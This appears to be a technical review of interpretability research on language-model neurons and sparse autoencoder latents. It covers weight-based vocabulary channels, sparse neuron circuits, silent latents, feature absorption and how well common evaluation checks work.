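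The neuron's clearest behaviour occurred when both terms were negative, which happened on 17% of tokens. The strongest of these activations often fell where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once", and the neuron made "again" more likely. These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's activations elsewhere ranged from −5.12 to 3.48, so a list of its top activating texts would have missed them. This behaviour depends on Swish being slightly negative for negative inputs, which researchers often ignore when they treat it as a smooth ReLU. The negative region also matters in ungated models such as Pythia 1.4B, where *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) finds neurons that use it to give very different outputs for similar inputs.

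Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, finds that in gated models nearly half of the neurons that matter for a prediction have negative activations. Listing the tokens that w_out promotes would give the wrong tokens for those neurons, because a negative activation promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

### Splitting a weight vector into vocabulary channels

Even with the right sign, a polysemantic neuron's token list may be a jumble. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate such a neuron's concepts using weights alone. Their method, ROTATE, searches near a weight vector for directions whose token scores have high kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values:

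kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is the score that a vector gives to a token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over all tokens. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If a vector gives 1% of tokens a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, the kurtosis is about 95. The sum of ten such vectors with unrelated sets of tokens has a kurtosis of only about 9.5, because sums of independent quantities get closer to a normal distribution as more are added. A vector that mixes many concepts should therefore have lower kurtosis than a vector for one concept.

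Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron was at the 90th percentile for kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. High kurtosis is a less reliable sign that a neuron represents a concept, because tokens that a model rarely saw in training can have extremely long embeddings, which produce high kurtosis even when the neuron doesn't represent a concept. The team's search kept finding these tokens until they excluded known cases.

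For each weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards a sparse set of tokens and the second penalises moving away from w. The method produces v by reflecting w in a plane that it learns by gradient descent. A reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so the search can reach any direction. Each v is a "vocabulary channel". The method then masks the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Four runs from different random starts found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

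Stability doesn't show that the neuron uses the channels. In a sample from Gemma-2-2B, the median rank of a channel's top tokens in the neuron's own token list was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ROTATE reaches tokens that a plain projection would never show. But random tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so we can't tell from the ranks alone whether these tokens reflect hidden structure or have little to do with the neuron, which is why the tests on real activations are essential.

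There were two main tests, on 100 random neurons in each of four layers. In the first, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more. The authors call the pass rate faithfulness. In the second, a language model saw a text that strongly activates the neuron and had to pick the description of the channel most aligned with that input from among five. They call its accuracy completeness. The baseline used the SAE latents most aligned with the neuron's gate vector, described in two ways, and the table gives the better of the two scores:

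| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | SAE | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | SAE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scores best in every comparison, and its channels clearly carry information about when neurons fire. Still, more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the first test, which random descriptions passed about a fifth of the time. ROTATE searches for channels without using text, but the language model that described them saw activating examples as well as tokens. The SAE baseline selects latents by geometric alignment, so its scores may not reflect how well latents would do if researchers chose those that fire on the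 same inputs as the neuron.

Reading off each neuron's top tokens in batches of 50 did much worse, scoring 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness on 20 neurons in Gemma.

Avrahamy and colleagues also ablated channels. For the gate vector, they subtracted a channel's direction and recomputed the neuron's activation. The activation fell towards zero on inputs that aligned more strongly with that channel than with any other, and barely changed on the neuron's other top inputs. Part of this result follows from the method, because they assigned each input to the channel with which it had the largest dot product. For w_out, they inserted the vector into a prompt in place of a token and sampled what the model wrote. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its own tokens by 87 to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24% on average. This is good evidence that the channels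 separate what the vector encodes. It doesn't show that the model relies on any of them in ordinary text, because neither ablation measured a change in the model's normal predictions.

One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has output channels that include one for "negative" and "positive", which a positive activation promotes, and others for "wasn't", "until" and "waiting", which a negative activation promotes. Its activation reached 2.76 on code full of comparison operators and −4.53 on "it wasn't until 1817". The weights contain both functions, but the sign of the activation determines which one the neuron performs, and there is no way to tell the sign without an input.

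### Selecting neurons by their contribution

A researcher who wants to know which neurons matter for a given behaviour can instead start from a run of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to choose between "have" and "has". The readout is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Each sentence has a partner in which the subject changes between singular and plural, and a neuron's score is

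(activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × slope of the readout

The slope is the rate at which the readout changes with the neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues compute it with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that are exact on the given input. A gated neuron multiplies two dot products that both depend on the same x. If g = w_gate·x, i = w_in·x and s is the remaining factor of Swish, held fixed, the activation is s·g·i. Multiplying g and i each by its slope and adding the results gives g·(s·i) + i·(s·g), which is twice the activation, so RelP halves both slopes.

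These scores are estimates, so the team tested them by intervening. They kept the top-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = (readout with circuit − readout with no neurons) / (readout of full model − readout with no neurons)

This is a different quantity from ROTATE's faithfulness, which concerns descriptions. They also ablated only the selected neurons, to check that the behaviour disappeared. Both tests gave nearly perfect results on held-out sentences with about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons, which number about 459,000. Circuits made of SAE latents were about the same size.

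Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. Researchers had used the MLP's output vector, whose coordinates mix many neurons, instead of individual neuron activations. Switching to activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Most had also estimated contributions with a noisier method, and switching to RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs. The subject–verb task is simple and uses templates, so the figure of 200 may not be typical.

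On a harder task, which asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The team picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. The neuron labels include a plus or minus sign because the descriptions differ for positive and negative activations.

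The number of neurons a prediction needs also depends on how we count them. Contributions to a logit can be positive or negative, and many cancel. If the positive ones sum to 80 and the negative ones to −70, the net is 10, and a few components that add up to 9 account for 90% of it. Reaching 90% of the absolute total would take components that add up to 135 out of 150. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the absolute method gave between 3,000 and 200,000 components per prediction, while the net method gave dozens. In a model of GPT-2 small's size, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net. Keeping just eight at the final position, and zeroing every other MLP neuron and attention channel there, was enough to produce the same token as the full model. Eight random components never did so in 115 trials.

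Weights can also help find neurons that matter for a behaviour, but the effect may be spread across many more neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their writing weights feed into five induction heads, attention heads that help the model continue a repeated sequence. Ablating the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the model's gain from repetition. Ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets matched by layer. The ranking clearly found relevant neurons without using any text. Comparing it with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons isn't a fair test of weights against measured contributions, because the models and tasks differ and these induction heads take their input mainly from other attention heads.

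## Can a latent match a concept's direction and never fire for it?

In the hand-built French example, latent A had a cosine of 1 with the French direction but stayed at zero on every French text. It is hard to check whether SAEs trained on a language model contain such latents, because nobody knows the model's true features. Bal therefore trained SAEs on a toy model whose features are all known, and tested whether the best-matching latents fired.

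### The toy model and the three measurements

The toy model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x is the strength of one feature. It is zero 95% of the time and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Column i of W is feature i's direction in the 8-dimensional space. The loss weights feature i by 0.9^i, so later features matter less. The trained model represented 22 features and dropped the 10 least important.

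Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on h and audited two of them, one that keeps 4 latents active per input and one that keeps 13. For each feature, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine similarity with it, and counted the feature as recovered if that value was at least 0.90. Over three training runs, the SAEs with 4 active latents recovered all 22 features, while those with 13 recovered only 11% of them on average. Bal calls the SAEs with 13 active latents degraded, although their reconstruction error was about 34 times lower. They can reconstruct h well without recovering the features because 13 latents can combine in many ways to rebuild a vector with 8 coordinates, and few of those ways require a latent for each feature.

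Bal took three measurements for each matched latent:

- Fired fraction is the share of inputs containing the feature on which the latent is non-zero. Bal used 500 inputs with no other feature present.
- Ablation specificity compares effects when the latent is set to zero on such inputs. It is the drop in the feature's output x̂_i divided by the average absolute change in the other features' outputs.
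- Steering specificity is the corresponding ratio for the rise in x̂_i when the latent is forced on and the feature is absent.

A specificity of 1 means the target moved no more than a typical other feature. If a latent never fires, ablating it changes nothing, and Bal records a specificity of 0. A weak effect would also give a value near 0, so Bal reports the fired fraction next to every ablation result. Bal calls a match causally inert only if its fired fraction is exactly zero.

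### How many matched latents were silent?

In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched latents in the degraded SAE never fired for their feature, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one. The median ablation specificity was 0 in the degraded SAE and 169 in the good one.

Bal's abstract wrongly presents the 17 of 22 (77%) as a share of features that passed the 0.90 bar. The 22 include matches below the bar, and Bal names only one of the 17 silent ones as above it, at 0.92. With a recovery rate of 11%, only two or three features can have passed. Most of the 17 were therefore poor matches that the bar would have excluded, so they are weak evidence on whether a latent can have a high cosine and still be silent. The two silent latents in the good SAE are better evidence, since both had cosines above 0.9999.

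Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic pipeline and counted only recovered features:

| Deterministic re-run | 4 active latents | 13 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but latent never fires | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Cosines of the silent matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

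These are the figures to use, though they come from one training run per SAE. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new pipeline converging to different weights. But the jump from two or three recovered features to 18 is far larger than the variation between the original runs, so I suspect something else about the training also changed.

Among latents that fired, those with a higher cosine tended to have higher ablation specificity. The correlation between cosine and log specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one, so cosine was a worse guide to specificity in the degraded SAE, where checking was most needed.

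### One latent for two opposite features

The silent matches with near-perfect cosines have a simple explanation. Superposition often places two features on one axis with opposite signs, as in the antipodal pairs that Elhage and colleagues found. Suppose feature P has the direction v and feature Q has the direction −v, where v has length 1, and suppose a latent's encoder and decoder directions are both v, with no bias:

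| Feature present | Activation | Encoder score | Latent's value | Cosine | Cosine without sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, strength 1 | v | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q, strength 1 | −v | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The latent has an unsigned cosine similarity of 1 with both features, but it fires only for P because of the ReLU. Ablating it when Q is present has no effect because its activation is already zero.

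Steering with such a latent can still produce Q. Forcing the latent to −1 adds −v to the reconstruction, which is Q's direction. Forcing it to +1 adds v, which pushes Q's output below zero, where the toy model's ReLU hides the change. Bal's first steering code mistakenly forced the latent to +1 and measured an effect of exactly zero.

In the good SAE, latent 78 is the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8, whose directions are nearly opposite (cosine −0.9998). It fired on every sample of feature 1 and on none of feature 8. Ablating it had a specificity of 535 for feature 1. When Bal forced it to a negative value, feature 8's output rose, with a steering specificity of 310. Latent 22 has the same relationship to features 0 and 5. All five silent matches in the re-run, across both SAEs, were antipodal cases like these, with steering specificities from 143 to 310.

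Bal therefore distinguishes between latents that are inert for reading and those that are inert for writing. A latent is inert for reading a feature if it never fires for that feature, so a monitor that watches it will always miss the feature. It is inert for writing the feature if pushing along its decoder direction doesn't move the feature. Latent 78 is inert for reading feature 8, but pushing along its decoder direction does move the feature.

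The encoder can never give latent 78 a negative value, so Bal's steering intervention amounts to adding −v to the reconstruction by hand. The toy model learned to output feature 8 when it receives −v, and it would do so even if the SAE had no latent there. The test shows that the model uses the direction, which is useful to someone who wants to steer it, but it isn't evidence that the latent represents feature 8.

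### Would a signed cosine be enough?

One could object that these matches should have been rejected. The signed cosine between feature 8 and latent 78's decoder direction is −0.9997, which is below any positive threshold. Using the signed cosine would have rejected all five silent matches in the re-run and left none on Bal's reference system. Cho and colleagues' token screens already keep the sign, so they don't have this problem.

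I think this objection succeeds against the most striking cases, and Bal largely accepts it. Bal notes that antipodal cases can be seen in the table of matches before anyone runs an intervention, because one latent is matched to two features with opposite signs. The sign also matters for what a direction means. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose latents can be negative as well as positive. In a blinded audit, the positive and negative sides of a latent rarely had recognisably opposite meanings.

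The evidence points against Bal's further claim that better training can't remove the antipodal cases. Bal's procedure reports only one latent per feature. If the good SAE had a second latent along −v with a cosine of 0.9996 to feature 8, the procedure would still report only latent 78, whose cosine is 0.9997.

The reconstruction error suggests that other latents were rebuilding the two features, either one latent for each or several in combination. Each feature is present in 5% of inputs, with an average squared strength of 1/3 when present. If its direction has length 1 and no latent fires for it, it adds about 0.017 to the average squared error. Two such features would add 0.033, but the SAEs with 4 active latents had a total error of about 0.011.

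Theory and other experiments also suggest that an SAE with enough latents will cover both sides. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the ideal dictionary when training penalises total activation. With a very small penalty, the best bias for data along one axis is the median, and the dictionary needs a latent for each direction in which data extend from the median. An antipodal pair of sparse features has its median at zero and data on both sides, so it needs two latents. Bal's SAEs use TopK instead of a penalty, so the result may not apply to them exactly.

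Wieciech and colleagues tested SAEs of different widths on synthetic data with 128 two-sided axes. An SAE with 128 non-negative latents almost completely failed to track the negative sides, but one with 256 tracked both sides at nearly the correct strength. Bal's SAEs had 128 latents for only 22 features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that in Gemma 2 2B, most SAE latents that fire on over 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so real SAEs do sometimes give one axis two latents. Another possible remedy is *AbsTopK* (2025), which keeps the latents with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so that one latent can fire for both sides.

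A signed cosine doesn't reveal when a latent points the right way but stays at zero because TopK selects other latents. Bal calls this competitive inertness. In the version of the French example where latent A's encoder points straight at French, latent A stays at zero only because latent B scores higher.

Bal has little evidence for this among recovered features. When Bal ran the same code on Windows, the degraded SAE had a fourth silent match, with a cosine of 0.924 and no antipodal partner. Whether this match appears depends on how the computer rounds the last digit of a number, because the feature is close to the recovery bar and the latent is close to the TopK cut-off. Bal also attributes most of the original 17 to lost competitions, but the cause can't be identified from a fired fraction of zero, and some of the 17 may have been antipodal. The mechanism is certainly possible, but we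 can't tell from Bal's data how common it is.

### A small census in GPT-2

Bal ran the same audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, trained on the residual stream entering block 8. The model's true features are unknown, so Bal estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. For each concept, Bal wrote eight prompts with it and eight without it, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. Because these estimates are rough, Bal lowered the threshold for a match to an unsigned cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept.

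One silent match in seven is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 58%. The silent match could also be another antipodal case, which would also meet the unsigned bar. Bal recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, so a latent that fired earlier would count as silent. This gap is serious, because *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in which setting a latent to zero had a non-negligible effect, and in 213 of them the latent never fired at the final position.

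Four latents were between them the nearest match for 22 of the 83 concepts. One matched eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines of both signs and magnitudes from 0.30 to 0.70. Bal sees this as a sign that the dictionary has too few separate directions. Alternatively, the estimated concept directions may share a component that comes from the prompts. Concepts shared a nearest latent more often when Bal added concepts whose prompts all followed one template, which shows that prompt wording can cause such overlap.

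### Feature absorption

In language models, the best-documented reason a latent fails to fire when it should is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described in *A is for Absorption*. Absorption requires a hierarchy in which one feature (the child) occurs only when another (the parent) does. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because the word always starts with S.

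Chanin and colleagues prove that sparsity encourages absorption in a simple case. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the parent and the child. The SAE sees either p alone or p + c. It has two latents, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on p | Value on p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − δc | p | 1 | 1 − δ |
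| Child | c | c + δp | 0 | 1 |

On p + c, the reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c, which is exact for every δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so a penalty on activation pushes δ towards 1, where the parent latent doesn't fire whenever the child is present. The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer with δ. If its length is fixed at 1, as in many SAEs, the child latent has to fire at √2 under full absorption (δ = 1), but the total activation still falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

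At full absorption, the parent latent's decoder direction is p, so even its signed cosine with the concept is 1. Its encoder–decoder alignment score, (p − c)·p, is also 1, the ideal value. Its fired fraction depends on the sample. It is 0 if every word is "short", 1 if none is, and in between for ordinary text. A latent with a low but non-zero fired fraction can therefore still never fire on particular inputs.

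In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on " short". Latent 1085 fires there instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations), about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When the model had to name the first letter, ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect of any latent. After the team removed the probe direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model gets the letter S from the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction.

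The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Dorrell's theory explains why it is so widespread. In an ideal dictionary, if one latent fires only when another does, the two point the same way. An SAE for GPT-2 small met this condition on text like its training data, for all of the roughly 14 million pairs of latents that Dorrell checked. Some pairs broke it on French, German and code. The gaps in a latent's firing therefore depend partly on the SAE's training data and may differ on other text.

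The word "absorption" now covers several phenomena. *HiPACE* (2026) studies cases where the parent's direction replaces the children's, roughly the reverse of what happens to "short". In its model, an input with k active children incurs a penalty of λk if each child has its own latent, where λ is the penalty per active latent. A single parent latent incurs λ plus an error of α²k, where α is the size of each child's unique part. The parent latent gives the lower total when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). Zhang, Yuan and colleagues warn that whether a dictionary keeps only the parent is a different question from whether a latent fires on every member of its concept.

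### Two ways to score absorption

Chanin and colleagues' score starts with tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fire. It then estimates how much ablating each of the other latents would change the model's answer. A token counts as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 and the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The score misses cases in which absorption is spread across several latents or a main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter information to the final position, so ablating a latent at the original word changes little.

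*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adapted the score to catch partial and shared absorption, and replaced the ablation with a projection. Each latent contributes z_i·(d_i·p) to the activation's component along the probe direction p, and the score is based on latents that supply what the main ones don't. In the version that *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses, absorption is full when the main latents don't fire and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the component, again with a cosine of at least 0.025. That cosine threshold is very weak. In Gemma-2-2B, where the standard deviation for random directions is 0.021, about one random direction in nine would meet it.

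The two scores can disagree because a latent may carry a direction that the model doesn't use for the task. Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, applied both scores to a new property, whether a word is capitalised. The projection score detected a single dominant latent on 12% of 130 tokens in Gemma-2, against 3% for a random direction. The ablation score detected no absorption on any of 727 tokens in the 2B model or 273 in the 9B model. The 9B model did the task with 91% accuracy, and the ablation score detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, so the zeros can't be explained by the model being unable to do the task or by the test being broken.

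Dvořák concludes that the projection score over-reports. But the difference between 12% and 3% is small, and their confidence intervals slightly overlap. Capitalisation was also the only non-spelling property with enough tokens for a reliable test. If the 12% is real, it could still correctly describe which latents carry the direction. This matters to someone who monitors capitalisation with one latent and wants to know where it won't fire, regardless of what the model does with the information.

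An ablation score of zero doesn't rule out absorption either. When Dvořák varied how well the model did the first-letter task, the ablation score rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection score stayed near 0.60. A model that does the task badly will appear to have less absorption by the ablation score, even if the same latents don't fire on the same words.

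## Which activation checks are informative, and what do they leave open?

Researchers can measure a latent's fired fraction from activations alone, without changing the model. They can also measure whether the latent fires at all on ordinary text, how often it fires, what share of its firings involve the concept, and how that share changes with activation strength. Each of these checks can refute a label, but a latent can also do well on several of them for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

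### Firing at all, and firing often

Almost any direction will fire on some tokens. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a million. By that measure, 0.1% of latents were dead in an ordinary SAE, and only 1% were dead in an SAE with fixed random encoder directions.

A latent's silence is more informative, but how informative depends heavily on the sample. If a latent fires at rate r, the chance that it stays silent on n tokens is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn = 3. A latent that is silent on ten million tokens could therefore still fire at a rate of up to about three in ten million, and a latent for an obscure village might fire that rarely. Before dismissing such a latent, a researcher should test it on texts about the village.

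The number of dead latents also depends on how the SAE was trained. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Qwen3-8B with the AbsTopK rule, and 92.4% of the latents died. When they fixed the length of every encoder direction at 1, none died. Both runs used the same model, so the dead latents were not evidence about which concepts the model represents.

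Firing frequency limits how well a label can fit. If a concept is present on a share p of tokens and the latent fires on a share f, their overlap can't exceed either share, so

share of firings that involve the concept ≤ p / f

share of concept cases on which the latent fires ≤ f / p

A latent that fires on 30% of tokens can't be a precise detector of a concept present on 1% of them, because at least 29 of every 30 firings must be on tokens where the concept is absent. A very frequent latent can still be meaningful. Only its strong activations may correspond to the concept, or it may track a quantity that varies on every token, such as position in the text. Each opposite pair of frequent latents that Sun and colleagues found could represent the two sides of such a quantity.

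### Precision and completeness

Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the concept is present. Completeness, also called recall or sensitivity, is the fired fraction measured on ordinary text. Suppose a researcher has labelled a latent "chess" and records its activations on a million tokens, of which 2,000 come from passages about chess:

| Activation | Tokens | About chess | Share about chess |
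|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 10 to 20 | 180 | 144 | 80% |
| 5 to 10 | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| 0 to 5 | 4,000 | 316 | 8% |
| All firings | 5,000 | 800 | 16% |
| Zero | 995,000 | 1,200 | 0.1% |

The latent's precision is 16% and its completeness is 40%, but its 20 strongest activations are all on chess passages, so anyone who reads only those will think the label is perfect. Ignoring activations below 10 raises precision to 82% but cuts completeness to 8%. The label may still be useful to someone who acts only on strong activations and can accept missing most chess passages.

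The weak firings aren't noise either, since chess accounts for 8% of them, about 40 times its share of the whole sample. Perhaps the latent responds to competitive games in general, and most strongly to chess. Reading a random sample from each band would test this.

A few hundred labelled firings are enough to estimate precision. Completeness is harder to estimate because the 1,200 misses are among 995,000 tokens on which the feature doesn't fire, and a random sample of 1,000 of those tokens would contain about one miss.

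The usual automated interpretability score has the same limitation. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model describes a latent from up to 15 of its top examples. A second model then uses the description to sort 50 sequences that activate the latent from 50 random ones that don't. If each sequence is treated as one token from the table and the second model recognises chess perfectly, it would score 100% when the activating examples come from the top band. It would score about 58% when they are drawn at random from all firings, because it would accept only 8 of the 50. Fewer than one in ten such tests would include a chess passage that the latent missed, so the score barely measures completeness.

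### Why top examples mislead

The warning about top examples goes back to Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an early language model that produces a vector for each sentence. The team treated each coordinate of the final-layer vector as a neuron. For a given neuron, they ranked sentences from four collections by the neuron's value and read the top ten from each.

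Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each list would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common. The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

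In a control, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or randomly chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of those made up of randomly chosen sentences. So a coherent list of top examples is good evidence that the sentences were not chosen at random, but no evidence that the direction is special.

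Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and share a topic. The four collections of sentences also occupy different regions, so the furthest neighbourhood changes with the collection. A direction's top sentences can therefore share a topic in every collection even if no concept becomes more common along that direction.

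SAE latents are sparser than these neurons, which may reduce the problem, but ten examples still show only a small part of what a latent does. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) found that latents fired at a median of 103 positions in a small test corpus. It is better to sample across the whole range of activation and to repeat the check on a different kind of text.

### Measuring what a latent misses

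Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated new test cases instead of searching through tokens on which a latent is inactive. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and asked for ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The language model never saw a description of the latent, so a bad description couldn't lower the score.

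They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind test, human annotators judged that 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. The failures therefore come mostly from the latents and not from bad test texts.

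Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, though 82 of 1,347 is only 6%. The true share could be higher, because they dropped latents that were too rare or that stopped firing when their examples were shortened, which removed 79% of the sample. The new texts also mostly imitate top examples. For the chess latent, they might all resemble tournament reports, and a high score on those wouldn't show that it fires on a text about a child learning how the knight moves. The test can miss absorption for the same reason, since the latent may fail to fire on a subtype that its own examples never include.

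Sensitivity was almost unrelated to firing frequency (correlation −0.06) and only weakly related to interpretability (0.24). It also fell as SAEs got wider, so features in a larger dictionary may have clearer labels but fire on fewer instances of the concepts those labels describe.

### SAEs with random parts

If a check is supposed to show that an SAE found something the model learned, an SAE that couldn't have found it should do worse. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines:

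- Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and the decoder learns.

They tested all three on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, then measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that latent. Causal editing swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's answer about the country changes while its answer about the language doesn't.

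The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieves all of this, as results from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
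| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder, which is much worse at causal editing, and the editing figure comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The Soft-Frozen Decoder also does well on interpretability (0.88), but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, the best chance match among all 256,000 tokens is about 0.10, so a cosine of 0.6 allows substantial learning.

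Both decoder baselines also let the encoder learn when each latent fires, which is what interpretability and probing measure. The Frozen Encoder is the fairest test of those two metrics, and it does noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The Frozen Encoder's probing accuracy of 0.64 is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. With tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept.

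The ties in causal editing are less informative at other sites. The score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. The edits barely worked for any SAE at these layers, so the test couldn't have separated good SAEs from bad ones.

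Trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so "match" is too strong. Korznikov and colleagues more fairly describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

Their other test measured recovery directly. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made some much more frequent than others, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on sparse mixtures of them. A direction counted as found if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth design, TopK, found 43%, and with equal frequencies it found 99.9%, as Shi and colleagues report. As in Bal's toy model, good reconstruction didn't guarantee recovery. Recovery also depends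 on the SAE design and on the data, which here lacked the correlations between features that real text has.

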